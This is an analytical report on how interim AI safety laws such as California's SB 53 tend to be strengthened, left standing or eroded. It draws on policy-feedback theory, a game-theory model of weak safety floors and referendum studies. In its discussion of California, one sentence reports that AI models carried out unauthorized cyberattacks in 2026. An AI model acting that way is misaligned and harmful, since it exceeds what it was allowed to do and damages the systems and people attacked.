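# Whether interim AI safety rules are strengthened or weakened after they pass

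## What an interim rule is and how to tell whether it has been strengthened

AI safety rules are laws and regulations that aim to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Governments have written binding ones only in the last few years, and most cover only some companies, risks or duties and leave the rest for later. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large AI developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Bills in the US Congress that would impose duties nationwide have not yet become law. The European Union and Colorado passed broader AI laws, and lawmakers in both places have since reopened them.

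Supporters of a partial rule often expect a stronger one to follow, and opponents often fear that it will. MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state legislation, called SB 53 "a small step" that gave policymakers a foundation to build on. AI companies had opposed the bill for fear that it would lead to stricter rules, even though it was more modest than the one California's governor vetoed a year earlier, as Albergotti reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (2025).

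In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Dickens (2026) is less sure that weak rules lead to stronger ones. Dickens wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. Weak rules might help bring this about by getting politicians used to regulating AI and by building things that a strong rule needs, such as a way to monitor who can train advanced models. But they might also cause "regulation fatigue", where politicians answer every new proposal by pointing to the rules they already have. After a brief look at the research, Dickens judged it inconclusive.

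Legislators will soon have to act on some view of whether interim rules are strengthened later. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and the Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), expects slow, incremental lawmaking to struggle to keep up with fast-moving technology. A lawmaker who wants strong rules and believes that partial ones get strengthened should accept a modest bill. If partial rules instead exhaust the political will to regulate, the same lawmaker has a reason to hold out for a stronger bill. An opponent of regulation would draw the opposite conclusion in each case.

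### Three kinds of interim rule

An interim rule is a binding rule that a government adopts as a partial or provisional step. This includes rules labeled provisional, rules with an expiry date, and permanent rules that supporters regard as a first step. The definition excludes voluntary promises, such as the accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed with President Trump in September 2026.

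US agencies normally publish a draft rule, collect comments and then issue the rule. According to ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, an "interim final rule" instead takes effect on publication, and the agency must then consider comments and publish a final version, even if it changes nothing. One federal regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, allows an agency to do this when the public interest calls for a working rule now "while keeping the rulemaking open for further refinement". Revision seems to be common. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in 2012 that agencies which had skipped advance comments often asked for them later, and frequently amended or finalized the rules.

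But the interim label doesn't indicate whether a rule will later be strengthened or weakened. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued its AI Diffusion Rule, an interim final rule that revised export controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights (learned numbers) of certain advanced AI models. On May 13, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of it, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

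An expiry date usually takes the form of a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) notes that statutes with such clauses make up a significant part of the legislative docket. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024 with a sunset clause that would repeal it automatically one year later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*.

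SB 53 is one of the permanent rules that supporters regard as a first step. Such a law doesn't require anyone to revisit it, so the word "interim" describes only what its supporters hope.

In practice, these rules differ in what happens if nobody acts. A rule with a sunset clause expires, a permanent partial rule stays in force with its gaps, and an interim final rule stays in force while the agency still has to issue a final version. Supporters of a sunset rule therefore have to win a second vote to keep it, while supporters of a permanent rule need one only to improve it.

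### How a rule changes after it passes

A rule is strengthened when changes after enactment make its duties, scope, timetable or enforcement more demanding, and weakened when they make these less demanding. Such changes are hard to measure. Researchers have counted the pages of the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules, but Radaelli and Rangoni (2025), in *Regulation and its metrics*, point out that a single sentence can contain a strict prohibition. Knill, Schulze and Tosun (2011), in *Measuring environmental policy change*, observed that most large comparative studies in their field used data such as pollutant emissions as a stand-in for policy. But emissions can fall without any change in the law, for example when a factory closes.

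Knill and other political scientists developed an alternative based on the content of the rules. As Radaelli and Rangoni describe it, "density" is the number of things a government regulates and the number of instruments it uses to do so. "Intensity" is how strict those instruments are and how many people or firms they reach. A lower limit on emissions raises intensity, and so does a lower size cutoff that brings smaller plants under the limit. A later revision added the staff, money and procedures needed to carry out a rule, because a government can dismantle a policy without changing its text.

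The most visible changes to AI rules are to the duties they impose. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the California law sets no minimum for the safety commitments companies must publish and has no robust requirement for outsiders to verify them. Adding either would strengthen the law. The paper also notes that a company can drop a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy. This kind of weakening is less obvious because protection can shrink in practice without a vote in the legislature.

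A rule's scope determines who has those duties. Many AI rules apply only to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, as each law defines them. Rules often set their scope with a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a model is covered. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute was the most suitable measure then available for identifying models that deserve oversight, since it correlates with capability and risk. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, and the AI Diffusion Rule used 10^26. Lawmakers can also narrow a rule's scope by grandfathering, or exempting products or facilities that existed before the rule from some or all of its requirements.

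A later start date weakens a rule for as long as the delay lasts, and may give opponents time to change it further. Raising or lowering penalties changes what a company risks by ignoring the rule. Enforcement can also change while the text stays the same, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule. Some time after the May 2025 announcement, the law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the department had still not published the formal notice of rescission, so the regulations remained unchanged on paper. Officials already had instructions not to enforce the rule, so someone who checked only the text would not have known it had been weakened.

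Courts can strike down a duty, or read it more broadly or narrowly than its drafters intended. A higher level of government can also preempt lower levels, barring them from making or keeping their own rules. The effect of a federal law depends on whether it sets a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. A weak federal ceiling would cut back every stronger state law at once. Democratic proposals in Congress generally set a floor, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

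Finally, a rule can drift, gaining or losing effect because the world changes while its text does not. Inflation, for example, weakens a fine fixed in dollars. Compute thresholds can drift either way. As developers spend more computation on training, more models cross a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which studied the EU and US thresholds, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed such a threshold by the end of 2028. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (ITHome, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). A rule that relies only on that threshold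 could therefore come to cover many ordinary models and still miss some of the strongest. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25, which it expects would bring more of its own models under regulation.

Some of these changes can strengthen a rule while others weaken it. For example, a state law taking effect in 2027 might require every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety plan, and have an office of 20 inspectors enforce this. In 2030 the legislature might add a yearly outside audit, exempt models already on sale from the audit, raise the top fine and cut the office's budget. Meanwhile, developers might have learned to train strong models with fewer operations.

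| Measure | 2027 | 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for new models | Safety plan | Safety plan and yearly audit | Stronger |
| Duties for models already on sale | Safety plan | Safety plan | None |
| Top fine | $1 million | $5 million | Stronger |
| Threshold in the text | 10^26 | 10^26 | None |
| Developers above the threshold | 6 | 3 | Weaker, through drift |
| Inspectors | 20 | 8 | Weaker |

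A lawyer comparing the two versions of the text would say that the legislature had strengthened the law, but someone counting the developers it covers would find half as many as before. The size of the staff cut also depends on the measure. The office has lost 60% of its inspectors, but the number of inspectors per covered developer has fallen only from about 3.3 to 2.7. No formula converts an audit into inspectors, so anyone judging the whole law has to state which measures they are using. For catastrophic risk, the most informative measure is probably how many of the most capable models are under a duty that somebody enforces.

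In 2025, Utah's legislature changed the state's AI Policy Act to last longer but require less. One bill extended the act by two years, and Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025) lists July 1, 2027 as the repeal date. A companion bill narrowed the duty to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI. According to Future of Privacy Forum, the duty now applies only when someone asks directly or when the interaction counts as "high-risk".

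### Tightened, left standing or cut back

Some years after an interim rule passes, lawmakers, regulators or courts will have tightened it, left it in place or cut it back. A tightened rule is more demanding on the measures that matter most. A rule left in place keeps its gaps, which can widen or narrow as circumstances change. A rule can be cut back by repeal, delay, exemption or a decision not to enforce it.

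Political scientists use a few terms to explain these outcomes. A ratchet is a pattern in which rules move in one direction and rarely move back. Entrenchment occurs when a rule, or a gap in it, becomes hard to change because interests and habits have formed around it. Policy feedback occurs when a policy affects its own later politics by building support or provoking opposition. Salience is how much attention the public and politicians pay to an issue, and a focusing event is a disaster or scandal that suddenly raises salience.

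None of the three outcomes is good or bad in itself. Cutting a rule back is right if the risk proves smaller than lawmakers feared, or if the rule was aimed at the wrong danger. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that when steam trains were new, the authorities feared that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and paid too little attention to boiler explosions, a much greater danger. It would have been right to repeal a speed limit based on that fear and to tighten a weak boiler rule. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser regard revision as a normal part of regulating anything that keeps changing, but they also think rules are more likely to persist than to be reconsidered, because agreement is hard to reach and institutions favor stability.

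People disagree about how large the risk from AI is. Analysts for the California State Assembly quoted the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. Whether someone welcomes or regrets a rollback will sometimes depend on which of these errors they fear more.

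### Selection and causation

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often each outcome occurs. Suppose that 100 partial laws pass, and that legislators later strengthen 10, weaken 10 and leave 80 alone. Historians then write about eight of the laws that were strengthened, four that were weakened and four that never changed. A reader of those 16 histories would conclude that half of all partial laws are strengthened, when the true share is one in ten. This bias is hard to avoid, because a law that nobody amends gives a historian little to write about. It is also too early to count a recent law as stable, since one that has stood unchanged for a year may still be strengthened or repealed.

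The EU tightened its regulation of credit rating agencies, the firms that grade how risky a loan or bond is, in several steps. Until 2009 the agencies followed a voluntary code dating from 2004. The EU then required them to register and accept supervision, handed that supervision to a single European authority in 2011, and tightened the rules on rating government debt in 2013. Radaelli and Rangoni chose this case because it was extreme, which made it suitable for showing how different measures of regulation work. It is therefore not evidence of how often weak financial rules become strong ones.

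It is also unclear whether each step caused the next. The financial crisis that began in 2007 came between the voluntary code and the first binding rules, and the eurozone crisis came before the revisions of 2013. The crises could have produced strict rules even if the code had never existed, and the code could even have delayed those rules by making the matter look settled. Dickens raises the same difficulty about weak and strong regulations in general, noting that a shift in public attitudes might produce both, one after the other, without the first causing the second.

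California shows how hard it is to tell whether a first AI safety law leads to further legislation. In November 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, the state unveiled recommendations for more legislation, including safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers, as Varona reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026). SB 53 may have helped bring about these proposals. But in 2026 AI models also carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, industry leaders asked for government action, and the state presented its plan as a way to fill a gap in federal oversight. Any of these could have led to the same proposals without SB 53. To isolate the law's effect, a researcher would need to compare California with similar states that faced the same events but had no such law, and few states have as many AI companies or as much experience regulating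 them.

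## Political reasons why rules grow, stall or erode

A theory of how laws affect later politics can help researchers judge whether one law led to the next when the order of events cannot settle the question. It predicts intermediate steps they can look for, such as a new lobby forming or an agency asking for more power. Political scientists have proposed about a dozen ways that laws affect later politics. Most of these ideas came from studying pensions, health insurance and financial regulation in the United States, so applying them to AI rules takes some guesswork.

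### How a rule can build support for a stronger one

The best-known mechanism is policy feedback, which *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) breaks down into steps. A law gives some people money, legal rights or access to officials. They then have something to defend and often more means to defend it, so they organize and ask for more. For instance, after Congress first made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, veterans organized to demand further increases. A law can also change how people understand a problem and what they expect the government to do about it.

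Legislators sometimes try to make a policy hard to reverse without changing the formal rules for repeal, for example by strengthening the policy's allies. Levinson and Sachs (2015) call this functional entrenchment in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*. One of their examples is a tradable emissions program. Companies that hold permits have a reason to defend the program because their permits lose their value if it ends.

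The benefits of an AI safety rule are spread across the public, and few people will join an organization to protect a small reduction in risk. The most likely new constituency is probably the people who earn a living from the rule, such as the auditors Illinois will require from 2028. If policy feedback is occurring, groups that the first law created or enriched should be lobbying for the second. If the same organizations campaign for both laws, with no more money or members the second time, that would count against the theory.

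Pierson cautioned that the evidence for feedback on interest groups consisted of illustrative examples, and that nobody knew how common such feedback was. Later writers have been more skeptical. Galvin and Thurston, in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, point out that new policies do not automatically create the conditions that make them hard to reverse. Jacobs and Mettler, in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, studied the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, and argue that partisanship and distrust of government can offset feedback.

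A rule can also build the staff and knowledge that a stronger one needs. If a law makes AI companies report serious incidents to a small office, the office's staff can learn to interpret the reports, notice dangers that the law doesn't cover and ask the legislature for power to deal with them. Pierson cites research on the Great Depression which suggests that existing programs influence what governments do next. Sweden already ran public works, and went on to adopt a broader policy of spending to reduce unemployment. Britain already had an administration to pay unemployment insurance, and found it easier to expand benefits than to create jobs. By the same logic, an office that receives incident reports makes it easy to add further reporting duties, but does little to prepare a government to test models itself.

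If this mechanism is working, agency staff should propose the later rule or supply the evidence for it. The mechanism fails if the agency opposes new powers or depends on the companies for information and skilled people. Pierson notes that this kind of dependence helps interest groups turn their preferences into policy.

Companies that a rule covers may come to want it extended to their rivals, who have not had to pay for compliance staff and new procedures. Either repeal or wider coverage would remove that disadvantage, but companies gain less from repeal the more they have already spent. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, describe how adaptation protected airline deregulation in the United States. Carriers that could not cope with competition merged or went out of business, and the rest rebuilt their businesses around the new system.

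However, a company that has adapted to a rule may oppose a stricter one as firmly as it would oppose repeal. The clearest evidence that such companies help rules grow would be if they lobbied to extend a rule to rivals it doesn't cover. Anthropic's proposal for a lower compute threshold is only partial evidence, because the company expects to face more regulation itself.

### How a weak rule can stay as it is

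A veto point is a stage at which someone can block a change. A federal bill in the United States has to pass committees and both chambers of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and then needs the president's signature. These hurdles make an existing rule harder to repeal or strengthen, so rules in a system with many veto points should rarely change in either direction. Frequent amendments in such a system would count against this explanation.

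A rule can drift, losing its effect as circumstances change while its text stays the same. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) found that most American social programs had resisted cuts since the 1970s but protected people less well against the risks they faced. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker 2019) lists other examples, including a minimum wage that loses value and a Department of Labor whose number of inspectors has not kept pace with the workforce. Opponents who lack the votes to repeal a rule can still weaken it by blocking every attempt to update it. Blocking updates is easiest where there are many veto points and the parties are far apart, and it attracts less attention than repeal.

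Galvin and Hacker treat drift as a deliberate strategy only when policymakers knowingly decline to update a rule. To show this for an AI law, a researcher would need to find proposed updates and the people who blocked them. A compute threshold that goes out of date before anyone notices has also drifted, but not because opponents blocked an update.

Drift can also create pressure for new rules. Those who lose from it often try to work around the old policy, for instance by building a new one at another level of government, though the new policy has to fit around what already exists. Galvin and Hacker compared four American cases, chosen to differ in direction and outcome. Drift eventually ended in major legislation in health care and welfare, but not in labor law or disability insurance. A long period without amendments is therefore weak evidence about whether a rule will ever be strengthened.

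Exemptions can last because they give the companies that benefit a reason to defend them. An exempt company saves money every year, invests on the assumption that the saving will continue, and would lose a definite sum if the exemption ended. The people it endangers may not know the exemption exists. Pierson uses "lock-in" for the general process in which people make commitments based on a policy and so make it harder to change.

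A policy's age strongly affects how hard it is to change. President Reagan could not restructure US Social Security, which pays today's retirees out of today's workers' contributions. A switch to private pensions would have made those workers pay for their parents' retirement while saving for their own. Britain's earnings-related scheme was less mature, and Margaret Thatcher's government achieved a major shift toward private pensions. If exemptions behave the same way, an exemption in an AI rule should be easiest to remove in its first few years. An old and valuable exemption that ended with little resistance would be evidence against this kind of lock-in.

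### How a rule can lose ground

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule costs each of five companies $20 million a year and is worth $2 a year to each of 100 million people. The public gains $200 million a year and the companies lose $100 million, so the rule is worth having. But each company has good reason to pay for lobbyists, while no member of the public has reason to spend an afternoon on the subject. Each person would also get the benefit even if others did the work.

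Public anger can overcome this problem long enough to pass a law. Afterwards the public loses interest while the companies keep lobbying, so the theory predicts that the law will gradually weaken, often through technical changes that few people follow. The legal scholars John Coffee and Roberta Romano disagree about whether such rollbacks in finance undo good rules or correct hasty ones.

Some laws with diffuse benefits do last, and Patashnik and Zelizer give the Clean Air Act and airline deregulation as examples. They argue that when such laws build lasting support, it is typically because they changed institutions in the public's favor or gave service providers an income to protect. Olson's argument therefore describes a tendency that the design of a law can counteract.

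Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, offered an explanation of why public interest fades. His issue-attention cycle has five stages:

1. A problem exists, but the public has not yet noticed it.
2. The public discovers it with alarm, and is enthusiastic about solving it.
3. People realize how much a solution would cost.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The issue leaves the center of attention, although the problem may remain.

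Downs attributed this cycle more to how the media and the public interact than to changes in real conditions. If a rule passes in the second stage, its supporters will have to defend it in the third and fourth. But the second stage can also leave behind agencies that keep working after the public has moved on. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that governments reorganized their agencies most during the peak of public concern or just after it. Downs's account alone cannot establish whether laws survive less well once salience falls, which requires statistical evidence.

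A policy can also turn people against itself. Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver, whose work Galvin and Hacker cite, call this self-undermining feedback. It can start when organized groups suffer losses that nobody foresaw. Farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups at first supported the EU's biofuels policy, but some turned against it as its effects on land use and food prices became clearer, and the EU cut back its support for biofuels. Politicians can also exploit voters' fear of losses. In 1988 the US Congress added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the health program for older people, and charged the richest of them up to $800 extra. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

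Self-undermining feedback can arise in a third way, when better alternatives become available. Such feedback may lead to a stronger rule, since a law that visibly fails can discredit weak regulation instead of regulation in general. It is present when former supporters turn against the rule because of its effects. If the only critics are people who opposed the rule from the beginning, their opposition has another cause.

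Backlash is open and organized resistance to a policy, and Patashnik observes in *Limiting Policy Backlash* that the policy itself sometimes causes it. Pierson gives the example of American regulatory laws in the early 1970s, many of which applied across industries and so made executives more aware of their shared interests. Companies responded by founding the Business Roundtable and reviving older groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce. This suggests that a narrow AI rule gives fewer companies a reason to unite against it. Opposition groups that form after a rule takes effect are evidence of backlash, but continued lobbying by the rule's original opponents fits Olson's theory just as well.

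Some politicians and companies claim that a country must give up safety rules or lose a technological race to foreign rivals. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which its supporters defended partly by warning that China would otherwise win. The moratorium did not become law. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that the claim rests on three assumptions: that deregulation would produce a lasting lead, that safety rules slow innovation substantially, and that racing ahead without them makes a country safer.

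Abiri rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months, so a lead may not last. Well-designed rules can reduce uncertainty for companies, and deregulation can put dangerous capabilities in more hands. The shrinking gap is less decisive than Abiri suggests, though, because a small delay could erase a narrow lead. Even if the claim is false, it can lead to weaker rules if enough lawmakers believe it or find it useful. If it has this effect, cuts and delays should follow news of a rival's progress, and tighter rules while a rival was catching up would be evidence against it.

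### Why some reforms leave politics unchanged

Patashnik and Zelizer asked why large reforms often pass and then fail to build the support they need. One reason is that legislators spread the benefits too thinly. The Model Cities program of the 1960s was meant to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. By the time it passed, 227 congressional districts were eligible to share the same total sum. No constituency cared enough to defend the program, and the government folded it into another funding stream a few years later.

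Reforms can also erode because they leave their opponents' power intact. Congress avoided this when it deregulated the airlines in 1978 by also setting an end date for the agency that had protected airlines from competition. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, however, closed many loopholes but did not change how Congress passes tax bills, and lobbyists later won new loopholes. Patashnik and Zelizer also expect trouble for laws that rely on weak agencies and for laws that pass narrowly on party lines, since the losing party has a reason to keep fighting.

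The main regulatory example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. The act left much of the detail to regulators, which gave the financial industry a second chance to influence it. In the first quarter of 2011, 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on the act. By September 2013, regulators had missed 61% of the 280 rule-writing deadlines that had passed. Republicans in Congress also refused to increase the agencies' budgets significantly, which weakened enforcement in a way that few voters would notice. The industry seemed to prefer a diluted law that would still give it political cover over outright repeal.

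An AI safety law looks vulnerable to erosion because its main benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen, and the companies it regulates stay as rich as before. But supporters can repair a badly designed law. The Social Security Act of 1935 began collecting taxes in 1937 but put off retirement benefits until 1942. Congress moved the start of benefits up to 1940, raised them and covered more people, and the program eventually became very popular.

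Patashnik and Zelizer synthesize earlier research and present two short case studies, so they have not tested how much each factor matters. With this many factors, any failure is easy to explain afterwards. Their account would be more useful for making a prediction when an AI law passes and checking it some years later.

### How firms respond to a weak standard

A weak rule might also make AI less safe before anyone tries to amend it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used game theory to show how in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. The players are a regulator and two firms, a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and an adapter that then prepares it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

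The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the adapter or both. The two firms then agree how to split the revenue. Next, the developer chooses how much to invest in safety, and the adapter chooses how much to add. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. The developer brings safety to level b₀ and the adapter raises it to b₁. If the developer's share of revenue is δ, the two profits are:

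- Developer: δ·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²
- Adapter: (1 − δ)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each firm. Because the costs are quadratic, each further improvement costs more than the last. The results below use values of 1 for r, c₀ and c₁, as in Laufer and colleagues' examples, and a fixed, equal revenue split.

| Floor on developer | Floor on adapter | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
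|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no regulation, the developer and the adapter each contribute 0.25 to safety, and the product reaches 0.50. A floor of 0.40 on the adapter is below that level, yet it reduces safety by a fifth. The developer knows the adapter must bring the product to 0.40 regardless, so it can stop spending on safety and still collect half the revenue. The adapter stops at the legal minimum because going further would cost it more than it would earn. A floor below 0.375 would have no effect in this example, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved by not spending on safety.

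Laufer and colleagues proved that, in the simple version of the model, whenever both firms get some of the revenue, there is always a floor on the adapter that would lower safety. Only a floor below the level the firms would have reached without regulation can have this effect.

Floors on both firms work better because they stop either firm from going back on a deal. If the firms agreed to reach 1.00 without regulation, and the developer did its half by raising safety to 0.50, the adapter would earn 0.31 by stopping at 0.75, compared with 0.25 if it kept its promise. The developer would earn 0.13, less than with no agreement, so it would not invest. With binding floors, safety doubles and both firms' profits rise by a third. Laufer and colleagues proved more generally that suitable floors slightly above the firms' unregulated levels leave both better off. They suggest this may help explain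 why some companies ask for regulation.

One simulation included three adapters and let firms invest in both safety and performance. A safety floor for the adapters alone lowered safety in two of the three uses, while floors for both the developer and the adapters avoided this.

The result depends on customers paying for safety. If they pay little for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people, firms will provide little of it without regulation, so a weak minimum standard would displace less voluntary safety. The model also assumes that firms obey the rule and that adapters can only add safety, whereas real adapters can remove safeguards. The result is not a direct objection to SB 53, which places its duties on large developers.

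The model covers how firms respond to a weak rule, but not whether lawmakers later amend it, because the regulator sets the floors only once. At most, the profits suggest who might lobby afterwards. With a floor of 0.40 on adapters alone, the developer prefers the rule to no rule, while the adapter would prefer repeal.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several of these mechanisms can produce the same outcome, so to find out why a rule became weaker, a researcher has to look at who acted and when.

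| Mechanism | Predicted direction | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Policy feedback | Stronger | Groups that the first rule created or enriched lobby for the next |
| Agency expertise | Stronger | Agency staff propose the new rule or supply its evidence |
| Covered firms' interests | Wider scope | Covered firms lobby to include their rivals |
| Veto points | No change | Bills to strengthen and to repeal the rule both fail |
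| Drift | Usually weaker in effect | Opponents block updates while coverage or enforcement shrinks |
| Interests around exemptions | Gaps persist | Exempt firms invest in reliance on the gap and defend it |
| Collective action | Weaker | Industry keeps lobbying after public groups have moved on |
| Attention cycle | Weaker | Cuts follow a fall in public interest |
| Self-undermining feedback | Weaker, or replaced | Former supporters change sides because of the rule's effects |
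| Backlash | Weaker | New opposition groups form after the rule takes effect |
| Race with foreign rivals | Weaker | Cuts and delays follow news of a rival's progress |
| Weak floor on adapters alone | Less safety under an unchanged rule | Developers cut safety work once the rule binds adapters |

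## Statistical studies of what happens to laws after they pass

Researchers who follow hundreds of laws can estimate how common each outcome is, which they cannot do from case histories. Most have found that laws last. Congress rarely repeals a major law, and is most likely to do so within ten years of passing it. In US states, a policy that barely wins a referendum is usually still in force a century later. But a law that lasts may still be weak. Few of these researchers recorded whether later changes made a law stricter or looser, and none studied AI rules.

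### Policies that barely passed or barely failed

Counting how many old laws are still in force doesn't show whether passing them made a difference. A popular policy will probably pass and stay in place, but it might also have become law a few years later if the first attempt had failed. Comparing all the policies that passed with all those that failed would therefore confuse the effect of passing with the effect of popularity.

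Regression discontinuity avoids this problem by comparing only cases just above and just below a cutoff. Suppose one state approves a policy with 50.5% of the vote, and another rejects a similar policy with 49.5%. Bad weather or an unrelated contest on the same ballot could have reversed either result, so which of these policies pass is close to random. If those that narrowly passed are in force more often decades later than those that narrowly failed, the difference is probably due to passage itself.

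In *How long do policy changes matter?* (2023), the economist Freitas-Groff applied this method to more than 800 US state policies put to referendums since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage. Freitas-Groff then traced each policy's history to see whether it, or some version of it, was in force later.

After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. So of every 100 policies that barely passed, about 40 were in force a century later because of the original vote, about 40 more would probably have been in force anyway, and about 20 were no longer in force. Many of the policies that barely failed were passed within a few years or decades, but after that the percentages in force leveled off. Freitas-Groff gave the example of Oregon, which has an income tax, and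 Washington, which does not, seemingly because of choices the two states made nearly a century ago.

The figure for 100 years comes only from referendums held by the early 1920s. Freitas-Groff also extrapolated beyond the data and estimated that passing a policy keeps it in place for at least 100 extra years on average. People who evaluate political campaigns had typically assumed about five years. When a reader questioned the estimate, Freitas-Groff said 50 to 100 years might be reasonable, which is still at least ten times the usual assumption.

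Freitas-Groff found that neither a policy's rated impact nor official forecasts of its effect on public finances predicted how long its effect lasted, which suggests that these policies did not last simply because they were too trivial to repeal. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete widened the gap between winning and losing proposals. The results were similar across topics and the political spectrum, and smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums showed a similar pattern.

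Close votes may not be typical, because a policy with wide support would probably pass eventually even if it failed the first time. A later draft of the paper added a simulation of this, in which the effect of passing was about 25% smaller after 100 years for policies with more than 55% support. That reduction is modest, but it depends on the simulation's assumptions.

Freitas-Groff attributes these results to a drop in salience after the vote. A policy tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then drifts back to normal. Few people later try to repeal a policy that passed or revive one that failed. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters changed their minds in response to a policy, or that passing a policy increased support for it. The lack of evidence is a problem for theories of policy feedback, at least when applied to ordinary state policies.

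The effect of passing was weaker for policies that got more news coverage before the election season or directly affected more people. AI will probably stay in the news, so AI rules may be less stable than the average state policy. The finding doesn't show whether they would become stronger or weaker.

Freitas-Groff also looked for signs that one policy leads to a further step or provokes a backlash. For example, a state that bans battery cages for hens might go on to ban the roomier "enriched" cages. The signs of either reaction were weak, and the effects were small. But the test covered only changes to the same policy, not whether a cage ban leads to other animal welfare laws. An equivalent test for AI would cover whether a duty to report incidents leads to stricter reporting, but not whether it leads to licensing or mandatory audits.

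The results for Congress are more relevant to partial rules. Freitas-Groff found that proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and taxes showed a similar pattern. This is probably because negotiators can adjust a tax rate until enough legislators accept it, whereas many referendum questions are closer to yes or no. When a policy can be adjusted in this way, an early defeat may have little effect on whether some version eventually passes, but it may affect how strong that version is.

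Legislators can easily adjust AI safety rules in this way, because they can bargain over the compute threshold, the fines and the start date. California's SB 53, the more modest successor to a vetoed bill, fits this pattern. Legislators who vote down a strong AI bill may therefore eventually get a weaker one. This evidence concerns what follows the defeat of a strong bill and doesn't show what happens to the weaker bill after it passes.

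### Second attempts after a narrow defeat

*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) looked more closely at what campaigners do in the first few years. It used data on 1,640 local referendums on preserving open land that 1,031 US municipalities held between 1988 and 2012. In most of them, voters decided whether to approve a tax or a bond (borrowing that taxpayers repay) to buy or protect land.

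For each referendum, Gill and colleagues counted how many more referendums the same municipality held over the next five years. They estimated how much this number jumped at the cutoff between losing and winning, controlling for the vote margin, local demographics, the state and the year. They also checked that municipalities where referendums narrowly won were similar to those where they narrowly lost, and found no sign that anyone had manipulated results around the cutoff.

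Municipalities that narrowly lost a referendum held 0.47 more referendums in the next five years than those that narrowly won, and passed 0.28 more. Of the extra 0.47, 0.3 came in the first year. Gill and colleagues interpret this as nearly half of the losers trying again and over a quarter succeeding. But they acknowledge that the method measures only the difference between the two groups. The gap would be the same whether losers held an average of 0.47 further referendums and winners none, or losers held 0.80 and winners 0.33.

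Voters were also more favorable the second time, with the margin improving by an average of 10.7 points where the first referendum had failed by less than ten. Voters may warm to a proposal as it becomes familiar, or the first result may have been unusually bad and the second closer to normal. Municipalities that expected to lose again may not have held a second vote, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

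On average, municipalities that lost an early vote never caught up in land funding with those that won. Many of those that lost did not pass a later measure, and those that tried again tended to ask for less money per person, though this pattern was weaker among close votes.

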